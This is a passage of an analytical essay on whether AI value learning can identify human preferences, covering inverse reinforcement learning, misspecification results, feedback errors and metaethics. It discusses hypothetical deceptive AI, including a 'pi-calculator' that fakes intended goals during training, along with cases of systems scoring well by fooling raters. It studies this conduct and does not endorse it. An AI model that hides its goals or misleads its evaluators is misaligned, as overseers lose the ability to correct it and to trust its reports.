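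Predicting users' behavior well can even conflict with serving them well. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated systems that pick one video a day for a user from a thousand candidates. Whether the user finishes a video depends partly on how well it suits their preferences and partly on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, exploit their weaknesses. Users finished about 77% of the videos when the system used both to pick the one they were most likely to finish, but only about 46% when it picked the one they would enjoy most.

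The order was reversed for users' welfare. On the paper's scale, where zero is the value of doing something else, the first system gave users about −2.4 and the second about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the scale themselves, so the exact numbers matter little. But a system that took a finished video as proof that the user enjoyed it would pick the same videos as the harmful first system, and its forecasts would keep coming true.

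### Why this is not the usual no-free-lunch result

The ordinary no-free-lunch theorem is about cases the learner has not seen, such as the commuter's wet school day, but a wet school day will eventually come. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation and still can't tell what the person wants.

A preference for simple patterns helps a learner predict flight delays, but when the learner has to infer a person's planner and reward, the same preference favours explanations such as "acts by habit" or "wants exactly what they do". So even strong evidence that simplicity works well for prediction does not show that it works for inferring planners and rewards.

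Gorman and Armstrong express the gap in bits as H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that reward and planner together contain more information than the policy does. A canteen learner with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% still lacks about 1.5 bits after it knows the chance of cake exactly. They conclude that normative assumptions have to supply the missing information, and compare these assumptions to labelled examples in a mostly unlabelled dataset.

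One critic of the theorem replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics, with the laws of physics as the planner and the initial state of the universe as the reward. Physics has degenerate pairs too, such as "laws" that ignore the initial state and list everything that ever happens. If simplicity can't find the right split for a person, the critic argued, it can't find it for physics either, so Occam's razor would be insufficient for far more than inferring preferences.

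This strong form of the triviality objection is partly right, since splitting one observed thing into two hidden parts is ambiguous in physics as well. But people mostly use the laws and the initial state together to predict what will happen, so a strange split does no harm if the predictions are correct. A value learner is meant to help people get what they want where they would have gone wrong, so it drops the planner, including the person's mistakes, and maximises the reward alone. If it has concluded that someone who chooses cake "likes salad, chooses perversely", it will serve them salad, even after years of correctly predicting that they would choose cake.

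### Would a weak assumption be enough?

Many readers respond that people are obviously not perverse. If we assume only that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out "likes salad, chooses perversely". We can also rule out "wants nothing", since a person with no wants cannot do well or badly at satisfying them. In the canteen example, only the right answer remains.

More data do not always single out the right answer, because the hypothesis that a person wants exactly what they do also fits the data. On that hypothesis, the salad on the tenth day was not a mistake, and someone who tries to quit smoking and fails wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail. To tell mistakes from preferences, a learner needs to know what kinds of mistakes people make.

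Armstrong answered one proposal of this sort by arguing that a learner will mistake people's systematic errors for preferences if it assumes that they choose well apart from random noise. If the assumption instead includes a proper account of human biases, and of how a bias differs from a taste, the proposal may well work, but someone has already done the hard part. This argument is convincing about what the assumption must contain, but it doesn't show that the assumption must be long. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a learner given minimal assumptions and enough data can infer the rest.

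### Looking inside

Another critic accepted that the two descriptions are equally simple but doubted that we can learn much about people from this. The critic imagined a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score, and a second program that reverses all the scores and looks for the lowest. If the second program runs on a computer that stores plus and minus signs the other way round, the same wires are active in both cases. The critic concluded that the difference between rational and anti-rational is only in the description. A brain might have a real asymmetry that the descriptions leave out, for instance if people avoid misery because it is bad in itself.

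Armstrong replied that saying a system has a preference always involves interpreting it, and that the two interpretations remain about equally complex. The chess example supports him at least as much as it supports the critic, because if the same wires fit both descriptions, we can't tell which is right by studying the wires. But the critic is right that the theorem covers only behaviour and simplicity. Someone who knew which brain states are suffering would have information that the theorem leaves out.

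Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility in an example about poker. Alice has a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites for this decision, but her action is the same. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

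But that works only if a variable called "cards" stands for cards, and brains don't have named variables. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would be a bridging law between brain states and preferences, much like the one a learner needs between behaviour and preferences. It might be easier to find, since a brain contains more detail than a list of choices, but observing the brain would not by itself reveal it.

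### Values that explain other values

de Font-Reaulx offers a more constructive reply, namely that people's values hang together in ways a learner can use. Most people have never had a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can predict that they would not want one, because it would threaten their health. The paper gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

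V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

In the simplest case, where missing out on x is worth zero, the impact of o on x is V(x) × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]. Suppose colleagues stop to chat at the canteen's cake counter, and a chat is worth 10 points to the person. If the chance of a chat is 0.8 with cake and 0.3 with salad, the company alone adds 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points to cake's value. A learner that knows this can predict that the person will switch to salad if the colleagues move to the salad bar, even though it has never seen that happen.

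This does help predict values that behaviour has never shown. The paper treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, and the formula does not remove it. If we reverse the sign of everything the person values for its own sake, every V(o) also changes sign, and a planner that seeks the lowest value makes the same choices as before. The formula constrains how values relate to each other, but the reversed values satisfy it equally well.

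De Font-Reaulx relies on prior information to resolve the ambiguity in a person's choices. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A learner that already knows he hates anchovies can infer that he made a mistake. That inference is sensible, but the learner must have found out somehow what Ben hates, and if it did so from his earlier choices, it had to interpret those too.

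### Is a roughly right prior enough?

Some optimists argue that value learning will converge on full alignment as long as the starting assumptions are not badly wrong. They reason that a machine that knows it is meant to serve human values, and knows its idea of them is imperfect, will keep learning until the idea is right.

This argument is sound for a quantity like the chance of cake, where a learner recovers even from a bad prior. When the data cannot identify a quantity, a roughly right prior still produces a roughly right conclusion, but more data do not bring the learner closer to the truth. A learner that starts with 97% on "likes cake" still has 97% after ten thousand lunches, and one that starts with 3% still has 3%. The first learner would serve the person well because of its prior, so an optimist could correctly predict that outcome but be wrong about how it came about.

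The prior must also include a sound bridging law. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* considers a machine that assumes people know their true reward and act on it with some random noise. If the machine gives someone heroin and they ask for more, the request counts as evidence that they like heroin, and supplying it becomes an efficient way to satisfy their preferences. A commenter objected that a machine designed to treat the person's reward as fixed and unknown would have no incentive to manipulate the evidence in this way. But he agreed that it could still learn the wrong preferences without doing so, and then act on them.

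A machine that assigns some probability to being wrong has an incentive to let people correct it or switch it off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has remarked that uncertainty alone no longer provides this incentive once the machine has updated on all the evidence. Designers therefore still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. If values are not identifiable, some uncertainty will remain even then, but further observation will not reduce it, so the machine will act on whichever account of those values its prior favours.

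Christiano also reports a more hopeful view, which he attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On this view, the problem may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science may advance as fast as AI and always provide a good enough model of people for the AI systems that exist at the time. Whether this would work depends on how accurate the model has to be.

### How accurate a model of people must be

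Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, usually deals with the ambiguity by assuming a planner. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people are more likely to take an action the more they value it. If cake is worth c to the person and salad is worth s, then

P(cake) = e^(βc) / (e^(βc) + e^(βs)),

where β says how reliably choices follow values. A person who picks cake 90% of the time has β(c − s) = ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, cake is worth 2.2 points more than salad, and if β is 0.5, the difference is 4.4 points. If β is −1, salad is worth 2.2 points more than cake. Researchers require β to be positive, and that one requirement excludes the perverse chooser. The data then determine the rest, but only because of the assumption about how people choose.

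Real people are not Boltzmann-rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person may depart from this and other standard models before those models lead to faulty conclusions about the reward. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

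*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the fullest account of how behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. Under the standard models, this ambiguity does no harm as long as a machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. A new environment has no such guarantee, because for a wide range of models, every true reward has an alternative that fits the observed behaviour equally well but differs greatly from the true reward in the new environment.

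One of their results concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. If the assumed factor differs even slightly from the person's true factor, no one can guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.5 means that the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

The canteen example illustrates how such a small error can do this. Suppose a reward that comes a day later counts for 0.90 of its value. Add to the person's reward a bonus of 900 points for each visit to the canteen and a penalty of 1,000 points the next day. The penalty counts as 900 points today, so it cancels the bonus. The person behaves exactly as before, and an observer cannot tell whether the bonus and penalty are there. If a machine plans with a factor of 0.91 instead, the penalty counts as 910 points, and each visit brings a net loss of 10 points.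 That loss is larger than the 2.2-point difference between cake and salad, and it would grow with a larger bonus and penalty.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a better inductive bias does not change which ambiguities are tolerable. An inductive bias picks one reward from each set of rewards that fit the data equally well. If every reward in the set is good enough, any pick is acceptable, but if some are not, the pick is wrong for some possible person. When error is measured on a graded scale, picking from the middle of the set can reduce the worst error by at most half.

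The proof supports the ceiling argument less than it may seem to, because it concerns guarantees that hold for every possible reward, including rewards that no human has. A prior that favours human-like rewards could still do well for nearly all real people. Skalse and Abate give only preliminary results for this probabilistic case and leave most of it to later work.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more encouraging conclusion, although it begins with a similar warning. It shows that when actions can vary continuously, for any dataset there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, and for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. But this person has to behave unusually at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen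 by accident.

They then rule out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make a person turn away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate will not make them choose vanilla. Under this condition, with a constant c that measures how strongly it holds,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model.

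Halving the error in the model of the human halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real human players in simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, and small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. This is evidence for the hope Christiano attributes to Russell, since better models of human psychology would then steadily improve what machines learn.

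Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation problem where it fails. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is a more important limit for the ceiling argument. They treat identifiability separately, so their result shows that a slightly wrong planner does limited damage once there is no ambiguity about which reward fits best.

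The two groups also measure different things. Skalse and Abate ask how badly a machine might behave if it acted on the wrong reward, whereas Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define the learned and true rewards. Hong and colleagues avoid measuring performance because some environments would turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large difference in results. The findings are therefore compatible. Better models of people reliably improve the learned reward in ordinary cases, but they don't guarantee good behavior in unfamiliar environments, which most concern people who worry about alignment.

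Researchers have also tried to let machines learn the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reports that learning a person's biases from data could give better rewards than assuming the wrong biases. But the method needed an approximate planner instead of an exact one, and the approximation worsened the results far more than the learning improved them. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

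### What could break the tie?

An objector can accept all of this and still ask what is special about values, since unidentifiable quantities are also common in causal inference, the study of what causes what. Suppose people who eat cake at lunch are more cheerful in the afternoon. Cake may improve their mood, or cheerful people may be more inclined to eat cake. Both explanations can predict the same pattern, so watching more people eat lunch would not show which is right. The formula p(b | a, data) = p(b | a) applies here just as it does to wants.

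Researchers solve this problem with an experiment in which they toss a coin to decide who gets cake, so that mood can't influence who eats it, and compare the two groups. The objector concludes that value learners, too, need better experiments and not a new philosophy. This is sometimes correct. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if a person always chose perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would settle what they want, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every score. They add that this need not work for people who make mistakes.

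In the canteen example, the ideal experiment would change what the person wants without changing how they choose. The cook tries this by making the cake bitter, and the person switches to salad. The switch is what we would expect if they choose what they like, but it also fits the reversed and habit accounts, because both fit everything the person would ever do. On the reversed account, the person likes bitter cake more than ordinary cake and avoids it because they choose perversely. On the habit account, their habit was always to eat cake unless it was bitter.

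In the experiment on mood, the researchers can see who got the cake. In the experiment on wants, they can see that the cake is bitter, but they have to assume that bitterness made the person like it less. That assumption is extremely plausible, and medical trials also rest on plausible assumptions, such as that the coin toss affects patients only through the treatment. But medical researchers can often test such an assumption with another experiment, whereas another experiment on the person's choices would only produce more behaviour that the reversed account could fit.

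The last kind of evidence that might break the tie is what the person says about their choices. They might say that they wish they had taken the salad, or correct the machine when it orders cake. To a learner that has made no assumptions, these statements are just more behavior, and someone who chooses against their own preferences might also misstate those preferences. The statements can break the tie only if the learner has some reason to treat them differently from the choices themselves.

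## Whether feedback can show that a learned value is wrong

Designers can build a learner so that a correction changes what it does next, which makes it treat corrections differently from other behaviour. This helps only if somebody notices when a correction is due. The second main reply to the triviality objection is that people often won't notice, because experience can show that a belief is false but not that a value is wrong. This practical form of the no-ground-truth view does not depend on whether moral facts exist. Even if they do, ignoring them may never hinder a system.

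### What the world punishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of this reply in "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. When a system has a false belief, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back" at its predictions. For example, a system that overestimates how much weight a bridge can carry will wrongly predict that the bridge will hold a lorry that is too heavy for it. Training can then correct the reasoning behind the mistake, which will also help the system reason about dams and cranes.

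He thinks goals get no such help, because there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, but many different goals are compatible with clear thinking. If a system's goal matches the intended one in every case its trainers test and differs elsewhere, nothing in the world corrects it. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people who could reason well enough to reach the Moon, where no ancestor had ever been. But it didn't make them all want as many descendants as possible, and many used contraception once they had it.

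Evolution is a single case, and a human trainer, unlike natural selection, can anticipate contraception and add examples of it to the training. Yudkowsky expects the objection that evolution is a poor guide to machine training. He answers that it is the only known case in which an outer process of trial and error produced general intelligence.

In his list, Yudkowsky also denies that the scores people give a system during training are a ground truth about whether it did what they wanted, because a system can also get a high score by fooling the people who score it. People's mistakes also follow patterns. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the hypothesis that best predicts their ratings is that confidence is worth more than accuracy, and more ratings will make a learner surer of it.

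### What training punishes

Matthew Barnett's 2023 forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* set off a long exchange about this claim. One commenter, defending MIRI's position, explained that a system that reasons badly about human psychology will probably also reason badly about economics and biochemistry, so its defect will show up in many places. A system that cares less about people, however, need not be any worse at predicting stars or prices.

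The commenter 1a3orn replied that this depends on how people train the system. A formula called the loss function measures the system's errors, and training adjusts the system to reduce them. A cruel answer can count as an error just as a wrong date does. 1a3orn argued that if examples of doing the right thing make up half of the training data and half of every test set, training penalizes wrong preferences as much as wrong facts.

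This is correct about the mechanism, and it removes one supposed difference between facts and values. When a network learns to recognise dogs, its feedback comes from labels that people typed rather than from dogs themselves. The loss function penalises disagreement with those labels, just as it would if the labels were "kind" and "cruel".

The defender of MIRI's position answered by imagining a system that is meant to fill the universe with diamonds but wants to calculate digits of pi. If it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds and that it will do best by going along with them, it will behave in training just as a system that wanted diamonds would, so training cannot favour one over the other. The defender added that getting better at one Atari game tends to make a system better at other games, but no skill tends to make it care about diamonds. The defender also argued that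 a system that has learned half of the goal, such as liking carbon, is under no extra pressure to learn the rest.

1a3orn rejected the claim about half-learned goals, arguing that feedback gets finer as a learner improves. For example, a system that has learned never to lie will next lose marks for refusing to lie to Nazis, and a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk. This argument is convincing as long as the trainers can keep grading. But 1a3orn also foresaw the likely response that systems that solve hard problems will meet situations unlike any in their training, where nobody has graded anything.

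The pi-calculator is harder to dismiss. A test that both systems pass leaves the odds between them unchanged, and the pi-calculator has a reason to pass tests for as long as people can still correct it. An objector can point out that "all emeralds are grue" also passes every test before 2050. But a geologist who waits will find out whether it is true, and the colour of emeralds doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. This difference between a hidden goal and a false generalisation matters only if training actually produces systems with hidden goals, which is a question for experiments.

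Another participant pointed out that wrong preferences have ordinary consequences too. A creature that feels no pain will burn itself badly on a hot stove, and neighbours may change or destroy a creature whose goals clash with theirs. Such consequences discourage a system from wanting things that damage it, but they protect the neighbours only while the neighbours are strong enough to impose them.

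### Errors that people recognise on sight

Wrong values are sometimes visible in the outcomes they produce. In Yudkowsky's older writing, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a building, and, as Barnett recalls, the device throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Anyone can see that this is wrong without a theory of value. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could also distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said.

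Barnett claims that people could ask a model like GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer, which would give them something close to a written standard of human value. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. Such a model could check far more outcomes than human raters have time for. But since it matches the judgement of an average person, it would probably share the mistakes that most people make.

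Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people can recognise the worst errors. He counts any future with survivors as a success, and he thinks that with unlimited retries people would find methods that work within a hundred years. Retries would help only if people could tell a failed attempt from a successful one. He worries that the first serious failure will leave nobody to learn from it. Safe tests can't fully replace learning from such a failure, because a system under test doesn't face the same options as one that could defeat its makers.

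The third step of the ceiling argument was that no later failure reveals which hypothesis about values is wrong. Yudkowsky holds that a later failure does reveal this, but too late. An objector can point out that engineers face the same problem with any machine whose first failure is fatal, and that a false belief about reactor physics can be fatal too. To answer this, Yudkowsky has to claim that a system's knowledge of the world carries over from safe conditions to dangerous ones better than its goals do. That claim is about how training works, and its truth doesn't depend on whether values have a ground truth.

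### Dogs and clickbait

Many errors are less obvious than throwing a mother out of a building. Armstrong compares two teams that train networks. The first wants its network to recognise dogs in photographs, so it collects examples, trains the network, corrects labels and looks inside the network for shortcuts. For instance, networks that were supposed to recognise dumbbells had learned to rely on human arms. A team can call that a bug because a dumbbell without an arm is still a dumbbell. Some cases are borderline, but most corrections move the network towards a definition of "dog" that doesn't depend much on the team.

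The second team, the clickbait programmers, goes through the same steps. Armstrong defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The team can measure only whether people click. Suppose the network flags an article headed "You won't believe what this surgeon found". One programmer removes the flag because the article describes a real discovery, while another would keep it because the headline promises more than the article delivers. Either decision is certain only to make the network agree more with the programmer who made it, even though it looks like debugging.

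Armstrong still thinks the method could work. Evolution has given people very similar assumptions about one another, so programmers will often judge what a reader wants much as the reader would. But he warns that these assumptions are an evolved jumble and not one natural category, so they may give bad results when a team extends them to new kinds of material. The programmers' assumptions will also sometimes differ from the users', and programmers are more likely to notice this if they know they are making assumptions.

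An obvious improvement is to ask readers an hour later whether they wish they had skipped the article. The answers would not depend on the programmers' taste, and they could expose a programmer who flags everything about celebrities. The team would still have to decide that regret after an hour counts for more than the click or the reader's opinion a year later. This is a normative assumption, but a short one that readers could understand and many would accept. Armstrong's hunch that a few assumptions may be enough looks reasonable, at least in this case.

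Comparing methods of learning values requires a standard for success, which is hard to specify. In one forum exchange, a participant said a key problem was finding a learner whose structure fits the world well enough to perform well with limited data. Another replied that nobody quite knows how to program the standard "this method learns human values well" without already using some notion of human values. The second participant suggested two possible solutions. Researchers could define good performance through a theory of people as approximate agents, which would not require knowing their values first, or they could find a method that learns the model of people and the standard for judging it together.

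The first participant answered that "performs well" had only meant picking up patterns that exist in the world. A single concept of "tree" that covers saplings and logs predicts better than two separate concepts, because someone who examines logs then also learns about saplings. This standard doesn't refer to values, and it explains why a learner might learn the concept of a dog without much help. It would single out what readers really want only if doing so also improved prediction. In the canteen, "acts by habit" predicted lunch choices as well as any other account.

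### Errors on which people disagree

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether factual labels can replace judgements about rules. They wrote four simple codes for clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. According to a University of Toronto summary, the dog code prohibited dogs that were large, not well groomed, or aggressive.

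The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and used 2,000 images or short texts for each code. For each item, twenty people in a factual group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any feature. Another twenty people, in a normative group, saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two procedures should agree, since the rule prohibits only the three features.

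On average, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the factual and normative groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The normative group usually found fewer violations. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. For meals on which at least a fifth of the factual group disagreed with the rest of that group, this rose to 63%.

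The factual group might have lacked context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. To test this, the researchers told a third group what the features would be used to judge, such as whether a meal was healthy and wholesome. A significant gap remained. It also made no significant difference whether the normative group judged violation or compliance, or whether people gave their verdict before or after looking for the features.

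The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the normative group's verdicts. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

A factual label can sometimes be corrected by measurement. A laboratory could measure the sugar in a school meal, although it could not determine how much sugar is "high". The verdict that a meal breaks the rule can be checked only against other verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative group's answers as correct because the aim is to automate the judgements people make. But they call this only "arguably" right, and they leave open whether it is better to settle the facts before applying a rule or to judge first and give reasons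 afterwards. For someone who prefers to settle the facts first, the classifiers trained on normative labels would be wrong because they are too lenient. The size of the error therefore depends on which standard one has already chosen.

Neither group seems to have made a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge whether something is a violation give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong verdict may harm someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate.

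An objector can say that ordinary experiments found this problem and suggested an ordinary remedy, which is to ask people the question one wants answered. A learner can be factually right or wrong about what people would judge. This is a good reply if the aim is to reproduce people's verdicts. It is weaker if the aim is to find out what a fair verdict would be, because the study shows that two reasonable ways of collecting feedback lead to different answers, and that more data of either kind would make a learner more confident in the answer that kind leads to. The study covers only simple rules and people from a single online marketplace, so it gives little idea of how large such gaps are on more serious questions.

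### Errors that the evaluator cannot see

A team that collects twenty labels for each item can see where people disagree, but if all the evaluators overlook the same thing, their labels will agree and still be wrong. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which trainers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré also cite more recent work in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

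In these cases the evaluators had false beliefs about what the system did, not wrong values. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball all along. Lang and Forré therefore propose that a learner should credit feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, an evaluator scores a piece of behaviour by adding up its features:

score = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it).

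One of their examples is about programs that an AI has written. The table shows which features an evaluator believes each program has. Suppose the evaluator values a security flaw at −10, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3, which gives each program a score. The learner has to infer these four numbers.

| Program | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
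|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (in fact 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 |

Suppose the learner sees only the first four scores but knows what the evaluator believed about each program. Program D's score shows that validity is worth 3. The scores for A and B then show that a syntax error is worth −2 and simplicity is worth 1, and C's score confirms this. But the evaluator noticed no security flaw in any of the four programs, so the learner can't tell from the scores how the evaluator values flaws. The scores would be the same if that value were +10, and a system that acted on it would insert flaws on purpose.

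With program E, the learner can work out that a flaw is worth −10. It can then lower its estimate for D from 3 to −7, even though the evaluator never finds the flaw in D. So feedback that is wrong about one case can still lead to the right value, provided the evaluator catches the same flaw in another case.

A learner that treats every score as correct does worse. After four programs, its data include D, which has a flaw and still scored 3, so it values a flaw at 0. After E, it has two programs with identical features and scores of 3 and −7. If it minimises squared error, it will value a flaw at −5, half the true penalty.

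The better result depends on knowing that the evaluator overlooked the flaw in D. An evaluator who saw the flaw and did not mind it would also have given D a score of 3. To tell the two apart, the learner needs an assumption about what evaluators notice, just as it earlier needed one about how people choose. Lang and Forré accept that nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model also suffices if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI systems, but they have not tested this preliminary proposal.

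### Learning when no feedback is perfect

The alignment researcher Abram Demski assumes that all feedback is open to doubt. His main example is language. A child hears plenty of mistakes and still learns to tell them from correct usage, although nobody can state all the rules. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski (2021) explains that value learning replaces a fixed goal with a rule for learning the goal, but designers may get that rule wrong too, and a further rule for learning that rule could also be wrong. He wants a system that accepts corrections at all these levels. Because people can comment on only a few of them, the system should also carry lessons from one level to another.

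The proposal includes letting people say how sure they are of their feedback, which helps with random errors. Suppose raters approve good answers 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, independently of one another. A learner that starts out undecided about whether flattering answers are good, and then sees ten approvals out of ten, will put the odds that they are good at 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

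Errors that raters share are more serious. Suppose that the learner also allows a 10% chance that flattery fools the raters, so that they approve of flattering answers 80% of the time whether the answers are good or bad. After ten approvals the odds are only

0.8¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 10.

A thousand approvals would still leave the odds at ten to one, a limit set by the 10% the learner started with. The suspicion keeps the learner from becoming falsely certain, but more approvals cannot resolve it.

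For such cases, Demski wants feedback that the system can reinterpret later. If someone shows that flattery fools raters, the ten approvals stop counting as evidence and the odds return to even, but if someone shows that it doesn't, the odds rise to a million to one. Either finding requires a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with flattering answers that the researchers already know are bad. For that, the researchers need a way to recognise bad answers without relying on the raters.

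Demski also wants people to be able to correct how a system thinks, not only what it produces. A system might conclude that people value whatever they approve of. That hypothesis would predict their approval very well, so failed predictions would not remove it. Demski suggests that people could reject the reasoning directly and favour hypotheses on which approval can be mistaken or manipulated. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because trainers could then penalise a way of thinking that failed predictions would not correct.

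A commenter doubted that people can give good feedback about abstract patterns of thought, since they often miss in the abstract what they would notice in a concrete case. The commenter also thought that a system with a merely adequate notion of being helpful might not need corrections at every level. Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's research agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, questioned the comparison with language because journalism and fiction have different standards, so there may be no single correct usage for a learner to approach.

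One way to end the regress of rules for learning rules is to have a single level that accepts corrections to its own reasoning, but the review calls this "highly dependent on its initial prior". It adds that different systems examining themselves this way might reach different conclusions about the same feedback.

Demski accepts that nobody can avoid all assumptions. He wants a system that takes a flaw into account as soon as people describe it, so that they could not improve on the system by pointing the flaw out. Such a system could take into account any fault that somebody eventually notices, such as the one the evaluator noticed in program E. But if no evaluator ever caught a security flaw in any program, people would have no such flaw to describe to the system.

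## Whether moral knowledge is worse placed than other knowledge

A security flaw is in a program whether or not any evaluator finds it. Philosophers have long disputed whether a mistaken value is there to find in the same sense. The no-ground-truth view can rest on any of three claims about moral facts:

- There are none, so a learned value can be neither true nor false.
- They exist, but people cannot find out what they are.
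- People can find them out, but only by relying on the moral judgements whose accuracy is in doubt.

The claims have different consequences for a value learner. If there are no moral facts, the learner can displease people but can't be mistaken about what is right. If moral facts exist but can't be known, the learner could be badly mistaken forever without anyone knowing. If people can know them only through their own judgements, comparing those judgements will expose some mistakes, but not a mistake they all share.

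### The burning cat and the proton

The best-known argument that ethics has a special problem comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In *Ethics and observation*, which opens his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he considers the principle that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. Suppose a doctor can save either five accident victims or a sixth who is much more badly hurt. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. But suppose instead that the doctor has five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man is in the hospital for routine tests. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up and give his organs to the five, and Harman takes this to refute the principle.

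People do test moral principles, but only by comparing them with their feelings about imagined cases. Harman asks whether they can also test them against the world. Suppose someone turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. The passer-by sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts that this is an observation of a kind. It depends on what the passer-by already believes, but so does every observation. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton" also needs a good deal of theory to see it that way.

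According to Harman, the two observations differ in what explains them. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail that the physicist saw. If the physicist's training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence for protons. The burning cat and the passer-by's moral upbringing are enough to explain why the passer-by thinks "that's wrong". Adding that the act really is wrong explains nothing more. Even if the children burn the cat because it is wrong, their belief that it is wrong explains their behaviour, and that belief could be false.

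Harman's claim has the same form as the canteen problem, in which a learner could predict every lunch without finding out what the person wanted. If people's judgements depend only on what they see and on their moral upbringing, a learner would find out a great deal about their moral sense from a million judgements. But once it knew that moral sense, further judgements would not change its view of whether people are right.

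Mathematics looks like a counterexample, since numbers can't be observed either. Harman answers that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. He thinks nobody needs moral principles to explain observations.

The better version of the argument in Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* is that people lose whatever reason they had to believe in facts of some kind if they learn that such facts play no part in the best explanation of any of their evidence. Schechter thinks this most threatens robust moral realism, the view that moral facts exist, do not depend on what anyone thinks, and are not part of the natural world. Schechter warns against a simpler version, on which people know something only if its truth helps explain why they believe it. Someone who sees a pot of water on a hot stove knows that the water will boil,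 although the boiling has not happened yet and cannot have caused the belief.

### Sturgeon's reply

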